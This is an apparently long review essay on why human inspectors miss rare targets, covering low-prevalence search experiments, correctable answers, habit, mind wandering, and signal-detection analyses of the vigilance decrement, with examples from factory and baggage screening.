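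In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) varied how often targets appeared. People's criterion changed with prevalence, as did the time they took to answer that there was no target, but their d′ did not change. Fatigue is a hard explanation to fit to this result, because it should have made people steadily worse as the session went on, whatever the prevalence.

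Wolfe and Van Wert also put a weapon in 98% of the bags in a simulated baggage search. According to the abstract in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010), people raised more false alarms, as expected if they had lowered their threshold, but they did not answer "yes" any faster than usual. This counts against the idea that people miss rare targets only because they hurry an answer they give nearly every time, since they should then have hurried the frequent "yes" answers too.

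### The two-threshold model

Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that prevalence moves two separate thresholds. A person searching a bag for weapons looks at one object after another. If an object looks enough like a weapon to exceed her identification threshold, she reports a weapon and stops. Otherwise, she keeps looking until she reaches her quitting threshold and answers that the bag is clear. When weapons are rare, she requires more evidence to report one and also gives up sooner.

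The identification threshold works like the one in the formula, but it applies to each object rather than to the whole bag. The quitting threshold has no equivalent in the formula, but people have a clear reason to lower it when weapons are rare. Spending two extra seconds on every bag takes four seconds per weapon when half the bags contain one, and 200 seconds per weapon when 1% do.

Eye tracking can separate search errors from decision errors because it shows whether a person looked at the target they missed. Becker and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Peltier and Becker tracked people's eyes as they searched for targets with a prevalence of 10%. People looked at fewer objects before answering "no" than when targets were more common. In 76% of the misses, they had never looked at the target.

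In the remaining 24%, people looked at the target and dismissed it. When targets were rare, people also spent less time looking at distractors and more time looking at targets, which also suggests that they judged objects differently. Peltier and Becker explained this with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence about an object until it reaches one of two boundaries, "target" or "not a target". If targets are rare, she starts closer to "not a target", so she needs little evidence to dismiss an object and a lot to accept it.

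The quitting threshold also depends on how long people usually need to find a target. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, a computer tracked people's eye movements and added a target to the display without their noticing, so the researchers could control how soon people found it. When people found targets quickly, they also gave up sooner on displays without one. In one experiment they answered "no" more than three seconds earlier, or 25% sooner, and looked at fewer objects. An inspector whose defects are mostly obvious may therefore learn to stop before she has time to find a faint one.

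### Search without an end

On a conveyor belt, each jar leaves the inspector's view whether or not she has finished checking it, and the next one arrives without her having to answer "good." If people miss rare defects mainly because they quit each search too early, the low-prevalence effect should be much weaker in a continuous stream.

Becker and colleagues tested this with 193 people who took part online. Some of them saw 240 still displays of 24 letter-like shapes, each for six seconds, and pressed one key if they found the target and another if they decided there was none. The others watched 24 shapes drift across the screen for 24 minutes, with a new one entering whenever an old one left. They pressed a key only when they saw a target. The prevalence was 40% for some people in each group and 10% for the rest. (For the moving shapes, this was the share of six-second periods that contained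 a target.)

Across both kinds of display, people found 48.4% of the targets when targets were common and 43.5% when they were rare. The gap was about the same for still and moving shapes. Becker and colleagues had expected it to shrink considerably when there was no search to quit, because in eye-tracking data about three-quarters of the misses had been targets that people never looked at.

Other researchers had found similar results in tasks where answering did not end the search. In experiments by Colquhoun and Baddeley in the 1960s, people watched groups of circles that changed automatically and responded if one circle was slightly larger than the others. They missed more of the larger circles when these were rarer. In *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect*, by Hout, Walenchok and colleagues (2015), people missed rare targets more often than common ones even when the pictures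 appeared in rapid succession and nobody could cut a search short.

In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, Chan and Chan (2022) also found the effect in a continuous task, where people watched for shapes that gradually turned a particular colour. But false alarms did not depend on how common the targets were. They suggest that people who have to answer "yes" or "no" about each display sometimes guess "yes" when unsure, because most displays have contained a target, whereas people watching a continuous stream don't have to guess.

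Becker and colleagues explained their results by replacing the quitting threshold with an activation threshold. In their account, a person has a rough impression of the whole scene before she looks directly at anything, and some objects in it stand out or resemble the target. She looks closely only at those that do so strongly enough to exceed the threshold. If targets are rare, she raises the threshold and looks at fewer objects. In a still display this resembles quitting early, because she answers "no" once she has checked those few. On a belt, she would look closely at fewer of the passing jars.

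This account fits both the eye tracking and the results with moving shapes, but the experiment is not a decisive test of it. The still displays stayed on the screen for six seconds whatever people pressed, so nobody saved time by quitting early. This may have weakened the usual effect in the group expected to show it. People answered "no" only about a quarter of a second sooner when targets were rare (3.94 seconds) than when they were common (4.20 seconds).

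Becker and colleagues did not track anyone's eyes either, and they acknowledge that some people may have looked away from the moving shapes, which is a kind of quitting. People found most of the moving targets in the upper middle of the screen, as if they were watching that area and waiting for shapes to drift into it. The experiment shows that people can miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when no answer ends the search. It does not show how many more targets people miss by stopping early when they can.

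### Remedies as tests

If people miss rare targets because they search too briefly, making them search for longer should help. Wolfe and others tried this in 2007 by preventing people from answering too quickly. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that the delay did not eliminate the effect. But people who have to wait before answering may have already decided and stopped searching.

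In *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010) encouraged people to look at everything by dividing each display in two and showing one half before the other. In one experiment the halves were the left and right sides of the screen, and in two others the objects from both halves were mixed across the screen. People still missed more targets at a prevalence of 2% than at 50%, although the effect was smaller when they could correct their answers. Splitting the display reduced the number of objects to search at once but did not change how rare the targets were.

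Researchers have also tried to keep people from stopping too soon by using eye trackers to show them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. People did not search more thoroughly, and the effect did not shrink. This result does not refute the quitting threshold, because the feedback never changed how much people searched. It suggests that people stop because they think further search is not worthwhile, rather than because they have lost track of where they have looked.

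Trying harder does not remove the effect either. When Miyazaki filmed people as they searched, they found more targets overall, but the difference between rare and common targets remained. If people missed rare targets only because they weren't trying hard enough, being filmed should have reduced that difference.

Findings are mixed on whether a second searcher helps. In the 2007 experiments, searching in pairs did not reduce the prevalence effect, but a later study by Kunar and others found that a second searcher did help. The adaptation view gives a reason to expect a second inspector to detect a smaller share of the remaining defects than her skill would suggest, because the first inspector has already removed many defects, which lowers the prevalence. *Pairing human and machine vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) calls this the fault-rate effect and notes that detection falls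 with each stage of reinspection.

The formula shows how large the drop could be. Suppose the first inspector has a d′ of 3 and sets her threshold to minimize errors at a prevalence of 1%. Out of 10,000 items, 100 of them defective, she passes 9,939, including 51 defective ones, which leaves a prevalence of about 0.5%. If a second inspector with the same d′ adapts to this prevalence and her errors are unrelated to the first one's, she will miss 31 of the 51 remaining defects (60%). With the first inspector's threshold she would have missed 26. In practice the remaining defects are also likely to be harder to see, so she may do worse.

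Peltier and Becker (2017) report in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* that only one of the seven changes Wolfe and others tried in 2007 helped people find more rare targets. That change was to insert bursts of displays in which targets were common and tell people whether they had answered correctly. False alarms also rose, which suggests that people had lowered their threshold for reporting a target.

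In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues dropped the yes-or-no question and instead asked people to pick the object in each display that looked most like the target, whether or not a target was there. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, people who searched in the normal way missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Prevalence had no detectable effect on people given the new instructions, which Taylor and colleagues call similarity search.

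This fits the adaptation view well. People who have to choose an object every time cannot declare the display empty after a brief search. They also don't have to decide how much evidence is enough, because they can choose whichever object looks most like a target. Evidently, they could still find rare targets when they no longer had to decide whether one was present.

An inspector, however, has to decide whether each item is defective. Most items are good, and if she picked something from every one, she would never pass anything. Gillies and Kosovicheva tried to get around this with a two-step task, which Becker and colleagues describe. People first picked the most suspicious object and then said whether it was the target. The low-prevalence effect returned at the second step. By then people had chosen the object and were looking at it, so they could not have missed it by ending the search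 too soon. They were more reluctant to say "yes" when targets were rare.

A factory might still use similarity search if it can have a machine measure one item from every tray. With 20 items to a tray, an inspector would send 500 of the 10,000 items for measurement, fewer than the 754 that the inspector with the midway threshold rejects. But at a prevalence of 1%, about one defect in six shares its tray with another, and an inspector who could pick only one item per tray would miss at least one defect in each of those trays.

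## The view that passing items becomes a habit

An inspector who has passed 200 good jars in a row is ready to pass the next one before it arrives. She may send it on while she is still looking at it. If that jar is cracked, she can pass it even though she saw the crack, or would have seen it half a second later. At least one factory project has used synthetic defect images to counter this inertia.

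The habit forms easily because it usually saves time. At a prevalence of 1%, about 99 good items pass between one defect and the next, and an inspector who is ready to answer "good" handles each of them slightly faster. *A Behavioural Perspective of Visual Search and the Low Prevalence Effect* (Hollands, 2024) treats searching as learned behaviour that its results strengthen or weaken. Finding a target rewards a person for looking, so a long run of good items leaves her looking unrewarded. Hollands tracked people's eyes and found that their looking increased again just after they found a target.

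Inertia could also explain why people sometimes realise at once that they have missed something. An inspector whose hand moved too soon has a reason to change her mind a second later, whereas one who has raised her threshold has already looked at the faint mark and decided that it is probably dust.

### Hand, answer and attention

Researchers use "inertia" to describe three different problems. One is a prepared movement. The inspector's finger is already on the key for "good", and she presses it before she has finished judging the item. Her eyes and judgement may be working well, so a button that undoes the last answer should help.

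Passing items can also become a habit through a bias towards repeating the last answer. After many verdicts of "good", an inspector thinks of that verdict more readily and gives it to unclear items too. An undo button would help little, because she believes her answer. Interrupting the run of identical answers might help more.

The inspector's mind may also wander while her hands keep working. This explanation overlaps with theories that attribute fading attention to work that occupies the mind too little. If she took in nothing about the jar, she has no better judgement to draw on when given a chance to correct her decision.

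### Taking an answer back

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 young adults to look for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among grey, slightly blurred photographs of toys, clothes, birds, fruit and vegetables. Each display held 3 to 18 objects and vanished as soon as the person answered. The next display appeared half a second later, and while it was on screen, ten of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

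Each participant saw 200 displays at a prevalence of 50%, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%. Fleck and Mitroff told them when tools would be rare and warned them not to start answering "absent" automatically.

| Prevalence | Missed, no undo key | Missed at first, with undo key | Still missed after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

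At the lowest prevalence, people who could undo an answer corrected about 34 of their 54 misses. They must have known which answers were wrong, rather than simply becoming readier to say "present", because 94% of all corrections fixed a miss and false alarms stayed extremely rare.

The timing also suggests that people answered hastily. Among people without the undo key, answers just before a miss were 231 milliseconds faster than answers just before a hit. Just after a miss, people slowed down by 161 milliseconds compared with the display before it. Nobody had told them about the mistake, so they had noticed at least some of their misses themselves.

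With the undo key, people still missed 10% of the rare tools and 4% of the common ones. Their corrections shrank the gap from 19 percentage points to 6, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence has no effect on misses when people can correct themselves. But only ten people had the key, and each saw just 20 rare tools, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real 6-point difference.

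The result is also most relevant to fast work. People took less than three seconds per display on average. Fleck and Mitroff say baggage screeners spend three to five seconds per bag, and the lens inspectors had a similar target of about five seconds. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day, so Fleck and Mitroff doubt that hasty key presses explain many of the radiologists' misses.

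### When a second chance does not help

Van Wert and colleagues replied in 2009 with a search through X-ray images of baggage. People could correct their answers in this search too, but they still missed a larger share of the weapons when weapons were rare. Kunar and colleagues found a result in between with divided displays, where the option to correct reduced the effect but did not remove it.

Rich and colleagues had already found a likely reason in 2008, when they compared an easy search with a hard one. In the easy search, the target stood out at once, as a red jar would among green ones. In the hard search, people had to examine the objects to find the target. In both, people missed targets more often when targets were rare. They seemed to stop too early in the hard search and to press the wrong key in the easy one.

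Rich and colleagues tested this view by making people wait for a minimum time before answering. The delay eliminated the prevalence effect in the easy search but not in the hard one. In another experiment, every display contained a target, and people reported its orientation. Low prevalence led to more errors when there were two possible answers but not when there were four, perhaps because having one answer ready is harder with three others to consider.

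Correction therefore helps when people have noticed the target by the time they answer or just afterwards. An inspector who passes a jar by reflex can call it back if she saw a crack running halfway round it. She can't do that if the crack is a hairline near the base and she never looked there. The FAA's inspectors failed to locate between 31% and 56% of the cracks in the test panels, and a chance to correct their answers would not have helped with those.

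Inspecting an item again is a different remedy from an undo button, and how well it works also depends on how visible the defect is. According to *Errors in visual search* (2024), people miss clearly visible targets almost entirely at random, so someone who misses one may well find it on another try. They are more likely to miss faint targets consistently. If the same inspector checks the same jars twice, the second check should therefore catch a larger share of the obvious cracks missed the first time than of the hairline ones.

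On a production line the inspector must also be able to reach the jar. Fleck and Mitroff recommend that screeners be able to rewind the baggage belt. A factory could do something similar by leaving a short stretch of belt between the inspector and the packing machine.

### Repeating the usual answer

If people miss rare targets because they have grown used to answering "absent", they should do better when they never have to give that answer. In an experiment at Kyoto University, 40 students looked for a T among L shapes. Half of them pressed one key for "present" and another for "absent". The other half pressed a key only when they saw a T, and otherwise waited for the display to disappear. Each student searched 600 displays at a prevalence of 5%.

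Students with two keys missed 24% of the targets in the first 300 displays and 37% in the last 300. Their time to answer "absent" also fell from 2.1 seconds to 1.6. Students with one key missed 12% in the first half and 11% in the second. Target prevalence was the same for both groups throughout, and both knew beforehand that targets would be rare. A growing habit would produce the rising miss rate seen in the two-key group.

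Hurrying would produce the same result, and only the students with two keys could hurry. For students with one key, each display stayed up at least as long as they had needed to answer "absent" in a practice session, or 3.4 seconds on average. In an earlier version of the experiment, displays without a response lasted only 2 to 2.9 seconds, and students with one key missed 25% of the rare targets, compared with 32% for students with two keys. That difference was too small to be reliable. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the extra time rather than from having only one key.

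Even with plenty of time, the students who had only one key missed about 12% of the rare targets and 3% of the common ones. They had no "absent" answers to repeat, and neither did the people who watched drifting shapes in Becker and colleagues' study. So repeating a spoken or pressed answer cannot be the only reason people miss rare targets.

*Search Termination Time in Visual Search is Determined by Expectation* (Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe, 2011) examines whether people answer "no" faster when targets are rare because they expect few targets or because repeating the answer has made them quicker. It concludes in favour of expectation. However, the study concerns the speed of correct answers, so a habit could still contribute to misses.

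Cox reported in 2026 that people missed more targets at a prevalence of 20% than at 80% when they received feedback on their answers, but not when they received none. A habit of repeating "absent" should form without feedback, because people know which key they have been pressing. But 20% may be too high a prevalence for a strong habit to form, because one display in five contains a target.

Some misses that look like habit may be guesses. The two-threshold model assumes that anyone who stops without finding a target answers "absent". Peltier and Becker (2017) discuss the possibility that people sometimes guess at that point, based on how common targets are. This would explain why they raise so many false alarms when most displays contain a target. An inspector who runs out of time and guesses "good" has passed a jar without judging it properly, as she would from habit. But if her supervisor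 told her that half the next batch was cracked, she would guess differently at once, whereas a habit should take time to wear off.

### Thinking about something else

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, measured how often people were thinking about something else when they missed a target. Sixty people in the UK searched 1,420 displays online for a T among L shapes. The T appeared in 10% of displays for 27 of them and in 50% for the other 33. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about the search or something else. They never learned whether their answers were right, so feedback about an error could not influence what they reported.

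People missed more targets when they said they had been thinking about something else, especially when targets were rare. They still often found the target while their minds were wandering. Even when they reported thinking about the search, they missed more targets if targets were rare, so mind wandering did not account for every miss.

Dewis and colleagues then compared statistical models of whether a person would find the target. The best one included mind wandering but not prevalence. Judged by the Bayes factor, which compares how well two models account for the same data, it was eight to ten times better than models that included both. Models without mind wandering did more than a thousand times worse. Read literally, this means prevalence hardly matters once mind wandering is known.

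Dewis and colleagues call that reading extreme and do not adopt it. The models with prevalence and the one without scored almost the same on a second measure, which estimates how well each model would predict new data. The researchers concluded that rare targets make people's minds wander, that this causes many of the misses, and that prevalence also has some effect of its own. They suspect that they underestimated mind wandering, because asking about it so often may have brought people back to the task.

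Other parts of their data fit this conclusion less well. People answered "absent" faster when targets were rare, as they usually do, but more slowly when their minds were wandering, so more mind wandering would have slowed the low-prevalence group down. Similarly, there were fewer false alarms when targets were rare but more when people's minds wandered. Something besides mind wandering must have made people quicker to answer "absent" and more reluctant to report a target.

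The low-prevalence group reported clearly more mind wandering than the high-prevalence group only after displays with a T. This is puzzling, because nobody can know before a display appears whether it will contain a T, so people's minds should already be wandering equally often before both kinds of display. The difference may be chance, since each person in the low-prevalence group answered the question after only about 36 displays with a T. Some people may also have noticed that they had missed a T, as people in Fleck and Mitroff's study noticed misses without feedback, and inferred that they could not have been concentrating. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same difference between the groups appeared when Dewis and colleagues looked only at targets that people had found.

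Dewis and colleagues assigned participants to different levels of target prevalence but could not control whose mind wandered. People who find the task hard or dull may both miss more targets and daydream more. Still, the study is a good reason to treat mind wandering and hasty key presses as separate problems. A person who presses too fast needs more time or a chance to correct the mistake, while someone whose mind is wandering may already be taking longer than usual.

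### Runs of identical labels

Habitual answers may also be visible in records of ordinary work. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the work of three students, all native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language. The students labelled 3,565 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. They labelled a training set first, then seven batches of about 500 tweets.

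Agreement among the three students fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the last, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Over the same period, the average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. Runs of five or more also became more common, mainly for two of the students and mainly from the fifth batch on, when agreement fell most steeply. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of labelling on autopilot.

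The runs are too short to be strong evidence of habit. Of the tweets finally labelled positive, negative or neutral, about 15% were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If someone labelled tweets in random order and in those proportions, the average run would be about 1.6 labels even without any habit. If a batch happened to be 55% neutral, 35% negative and 10% positive, the average would rise to about 1.8. Longer runs could therefore come from a change in the tweets or in how the students understood the labels.

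Agreement depended more on when the students worked. It was 98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The gaps were much longer in the later batches, averaging over 20 days in the seventh, as deadlines and the end of the semester approached. Because the gaps and the runs grew together, three people's records cannot show which mattered, or whether lower engagement caused both. The students' speed does not explain the fall in agreement either, because they sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was still stable.

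Labelling tweets also differed from inspection because no single label fitted most of the tweets and nobody knew the right answers, so two people could disagree without either being careless. In a factory with a prevalence of 1%, even a perfect inspector would judge about 100 items in a row to be good, on average. A supervisor could learn from the length of these runs only by comparing it with the number of defects that really passed.

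### Distinguishing habit from caution

False alarms help distinguish an inspector who has become more cautious about rejecting items from one who has stopped judging some of them. In the earlier 10,000-item example, the inspector caught 93 of 100 defects and rejected 661 good items. Suppose she passes a random quarter of the items automatically and judges the rest as before. She will catch about 70 defects and reject about 496 good items. If she instead judged every item but raised her threshold for rejection until she caught only 70 defects, she would reject about 65 good items. She misses about 30 defects in both cases, but raises more than seven times as many false alarms in the first.

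The same calculation works for the people in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment who had no undo key. Their hit rate fell from 90% at a prevalence of 50% to 69% at 2%. If they had done this by answering "absent" without judging some of the displays, their false-alarm rate should have fallen by the same proportion, from 0.70% to 0.54%. It fell to 0.06%, which is about 6 false alarms in 9,800 displays instead of the expected 53. By the formulas for d′ and c, their d′ stayed at about 3.7 while c rose from 0.6 to 1.4, exactly as if they had become more cautious. (These figures rest on a handful of false alarms at each prevalence, so they are only approximate.)

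But the people who could correct their answers started with nearly the same miss rates, and they corrected most of their misses on rare targets. An inspector who is ready to press "absent" will seldom press "present" by mistake, so a prepared movement reduces false alarms just as a stricter threshold does. Hits and false alarms alone cannot distinguish the two, so an experimenter also has to ask for a second, unhurried answer. If the inspector changes her answer without seeing the item again, she probably responded too quickly the first time. If she keeps it, her threshold may have been too strict, or she may never have seen the defect, and eye tracking could help to show which.

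An experimenter could test for a bias towards repeating the last answer by telling the inspector the prevalence, keeping it constant and presenting defects in random order. At a prevalence of 1%, the last 50 items will all have been good about 60% of the time, and the next one still has a 1% chance of being defective. An inspector who has adapted to the stated prevalence should miss the same share of defects after 5 good items as after 50, while a habit that builds up would make her miss more after 50. The experimenter would have to compare runs from the same part of the session to rule out tiredness. The inspector would also have to believe the stated prevalence. Otherwise a long run of good items is a sensible reason to expect fewer defects, and she might raise her threshold for reporting one without any habit.

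## Whether tired inspectors see less or report less

Suppose an inspector checking jars catches 93% of the defects at the start of her shift and 80% an hour later. Her sensitivity may have fallen, meaning she sees less, or her criterion may have risen, meaning she demands more evidence before she rejects a jar. Or she may judge most jars as she did at the start and pass the others without paying attention to them, which researchers call lapsing.

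The inspector in this table starts with a d′ of 3 and no bias toward either answer. Her false alarms would differ depending on whether she began to see less or report less.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Calculated d′ | Calculated c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 93% | 6.7% | 3.0 | 0 |
| Later, if she sees less | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0 |
| Later, if she demands more evidence | 80% | 1.5% | 3.0 | 0.7 |
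| Later, if she lapses on one jar in seven | 80% | 5.7% | 2.4 | 0.4 |

An inspector who sees less needs better lighting, a reference jar beside the belt or perhaps a rest. These would do little for an inspector who now needs stronger evidence before she reports a defect, but her supervisor could tell her how common defects are or how serious a miss is. An inspector whose attention lapses can miss even a crack that runs halfway round the jar, so a second inspector would catch many of her misses.

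An inspector whose attention sometimes lapses still judges the jars she attends to as skillfully as before, and by the same standard of evidence. But a researcher who knows only her hits and false alarms could easily conclude that she sees less and has become more cautious.

### Opposite answers in 1963

Before the 1960s, most vigilance researchers treated false alarms as guesses and used them only to estimate how many hits were lucky guesses too. At a symposium in 1961, the psychologist Donald Broadbent argued that people detect fewer signals as a watch goes on because their criterion shifts, while their d′ stays the same.

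Klein and Feltmate describe two tests of this idea, both published in 1963, that reached opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a more conservative criterion and no loss of sensitivity, but the hit rate did not fall in their experiment, so there was no decline to explain. Jane Mackworth and Taylor asked people to watch a steadily moving clock hand and report its brief pauses. They found that sensitivity (d′) fell, even in a forced-choice version where people had to pick an answer every time and so could not become more reluctant to report.

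Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965 with a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds and was occasionally a little brighter. After each flash, people pressed one of four keys to show whether they thought it was brighter and whether they were sure. Again they found no fall in d′.

The pace of the task explained part of the disagreement. Jane Mackworth later found that d′ fell when ordinary flashes came in quick succession but not when they came slowly. By 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, had reviewed about 30 more studies, half of them industrial. The criterion consistently rose across these studies, and this often accounted for the whole decline in hits. Where d′ fell significantly, it fell by about 20%.

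In 1963, Jerison and Pickett suggested a third possibility, that people keep deciding, not always deliberately, whether to attend to the display at all. Someone who looks away or daydreams for a minute makes no reports in that minute, right or wrong. Researchers could not tell from hits and false alarms how often this happened.

### Expecting too many defects

A criterion may rise during a watch because people begin with the wrong idea of how common signals are. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun had people watch for a slightly larger circle and varied how often it appeared, from 2% to 36% of displays. Over time, people reported fewer larger circles and raised fewer false alarms, while d′ stayed the same. Their criterion rose more when larger circles were rare, as it should if they had begun by expecting more of them.

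Craig proposed in 1978 that people try to make about as many reports as there are signals, which psychologists call probability matching. At first they overestimate the number of signals and report too often. As they learn the true rate, they report less, and both hits and false alarms fall. Craig found strong support for this in 30 published studies.

Practice can create such an expectation. Suppose an inspector with a d′ of 3 trains on trays in which 10% of the items are defective, and learns to report about one item in ten. On the line, only 1% are defective. If she keeps the same threshold for 10,000 items, she catches 83 of the 100 defects and rejects 193 good items. Once she has learned to report only about 100 items in 10,000, she catches 63 defects and rejects 37 good items, so her hit rate has fallen by 20 percentage points without any fatigue.

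Training the inspector on trays with 1% defects would remove this decline, but only because she would catch 63% of defects from the start, so a steady hit rate does not prove that inspection is good.

Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings Discussed in Thomson*, point out that Craig regarded probability matching as a by-product of poor training, and they do not accept it as typical of vigilance tasks. Probability matching may still be common at work, because a trainer who wants people to see many kinds of defect in one afternoon has to show them far more defects than the line produces.

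### Whether sensitivity really falls

The best evidence that sensitivity really falls comes from fast tasks in which people compare each item with a remembered standard. Parasuraman found the loss only under those conditions in his experiment with sounds, then tested for it with lights. In one version, people watched two flashing lights and reported when both became slightly dimmer, so they had to remember the usual brightness. In two other versions, only one light became dimmer or had a small circle in it, so people could compare the lights directly. Hits fell in all three versions, but d′ fell only in the one that relied on memory.

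The 1995 meta-analysis by See and others complicates this account. For each of 138 conditions, they divided the fall in sensitivity from the first to the last part of the watch by a measure of random variation. The average was 0.71, a substantial decline. But in fast tasks with sensory signals, such as changes in brightness, the decline was about as large when the standard was in view (0.74) as when people had to remember it (0.72).

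In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek questioned whether such figures measured sensitivity. Many modern vigilance tasks are so short or so easy that people raise almost no false alarms. If the criterion rises, hits fall but false alarms can barely fall any further, so the calculated d′ drops even if sensitivity has not changed.

An inspector with a d′ of 4 might report 84% of the targets early in a session and 69% later, only because her criterion has risen. Her underlying false-alarm rate would fall from 0.13% to 0.02%. If she sees 200 good items in each part of the session, she will probably raise no false alarms in either. The formula for d′ cannot use a rate of zero, so a researcher might enter half a false alarm for each part. Her calculated d′ would then drop from 3.8 to 3.3, although she can tell targets from other items as well as before.

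Thomson and colleagues tested their argument with a task in which people looked for words that named four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named ordinary objects. For the second group, some named creatures without four legs, and these lures, which were easy to mistake for targets, were as common as the targets. Sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups when the researchers counted all the words. But when they counted only the targets and lures, which did draw false alarms, the criterion still rose but sensitivity no longer fell.

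Fraulini and colleagues replied that a lack of false alarms also distorts measures of the criterion, so it cannot prove that sensitivity stayed the same. This is a fair objection to treating every decline as a change of criterion. They also cited the large declines in the meta-analysis, which researchers had found with both d′ and A′, another common index of sensitivity. That argument is now weaker because Klein and Feltmate describe simulations by McCarley, Yamani and Gyles in which A′ fell when only the criterion moved, and combining many studies does not correct an error that many of them share.

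Recognising animal names is a very different task from finding hairline cracks. The experiment with lures shows that a change of criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity, but an inspector's vision or memory for a standard might still get worse after an hour.

### Testing with defects of many sizes

McCarley and Yamani found a way to separate the explanations by varying the strength of the signal. Suppose an inspector checks sound jars and jars with cracks of many lengths. A psychometric curve plots the share she rejects at each crack length. It is usually S-shaped, because she rejects few jars with tiny cracks and nearly all jars with long ones.

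If an inspector becomes worse at telling long cracks from short ones, the curve of her rejection rate against crack length becomes less steep. If she demands more evidence before rejecting a jar, the whole curve shifts toward longer cracks. If her attention lapses, the top of the curve drops, because she misses some cracks she could not miss while paying attention. If she guesses, the bottom rises, because she rejects some jars in which she sees no crack.

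McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared the first and last blocks of a visual task done by 99 young adults. They found evidence of a higher criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses in the last block.

Later studies gave little support to the claim that sensitivity falls. In *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, Gyles and colleagues (2021) repeated the test online and compared the first four minutes with the last four. They found decisive evidence for more lapses and strong evidence for a higher criterion. The evidence for lower sensitivity was only "anecdotal", a statistical label for data that barely favour one side. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, registered their plan in advance and also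 attributed most of the decline to the criterion and lapses.

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026), was designed to create conditions that should reduce sensitivity. Its 356 participants watched pairs of small marks appear amid flickering visual noise, 40 pairs a minute, and had to report any pair further apart than a set distance. Over time their criterion rose, they lapsed more and they guessed "yes" less often. The data gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study that had seemed to show such a loss, and concluded that a badly specified statistical model had produced the apparent loss.

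Much of this work comes from one circle of researchers, but another team found the same pattern in a different task, in which 553 people had to notice when an arrow appeared slightly above or below its usual place. An ordinary analysis had shown sensitivity falling, but when the team fitted psychometric curves to the same data, the apparent loss turned out to be lapses.

Reviewers in 2025 were more cautious about ruling out sensitivity loss altogether. Hemmerich and colleagues wrote that in studies using psychometric curves, only the changes in criterion and lapses had proved robust. Klein and Feltmate agreed that lapses, guesses and very low false-alarm rates can all create a false decline in d′. But they thought this didn't justify concluding that sensitivity never falls, and they wanted researchers to repeat the older comparisons of fast and slow tasks with better methods.

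Skinner and Giesbrecht proposed a task in which most pictures stay on the screen for 0.8 seconds and people report the few that stay for 1.12 seconds. Detection declines within about three minutes, so researchers can measure the decline several times in one session. Researchers would still have to encourage people to report more freely, because false alarms are rare in this task too. *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that the criterion changed in a continuous task while sensitivity did not decline.

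Other researchers still find that d′ falls. In an experiment in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people judged 900 items in 18 minutes. Their d′ fell sharply without feedback and less with it. But the analysis relied on hits and false alarms, and more frequent lapses would lower d′ in the same way.

The evidence now favours a higher criterion and more lapses as the usual causes of the decline. It is less informative about tasks that require a search, because the tasks with marks and arrows gave people almost nothing to search. An inspector who looks at only half of a jar may miss a crack without lapsing or raising her criterion.

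### What a break can restore

Rest breaks are another way to test these explanations. A break should help an inspector who is tired or whose attention has begun to lapse, but it should do little for one who has correctly learned that defects are rare, because they will be just as rare when she returns.

Breaks do help in tasks like Mackworth's clock. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which people watched such a clock and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they detected fewer double jumps and responded to the light more slowly as time went on. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both changes. Such short pauses seem unlikely to have changed what people knew about the number of double jumps.

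Airport baggage screening gave a different result. European rules require security officers to take a ten-minute break or do another job after at most 20 minutes of inspecting X-ray images. In Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, 71 working screeners each inspected simulated bags in two one-hour sessions. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, while the other worked straight through. A gun, knife or bomb appeared in half the bags in one session and in 12.5% in the other.

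Detection did not decline in either group, and breaks made no measurable difference to hits or false alarms, but screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress. Each screener did only two long sessions, several weeks apart, so Buser and colleagues caution that repeated long sessions might eventually affect performance.

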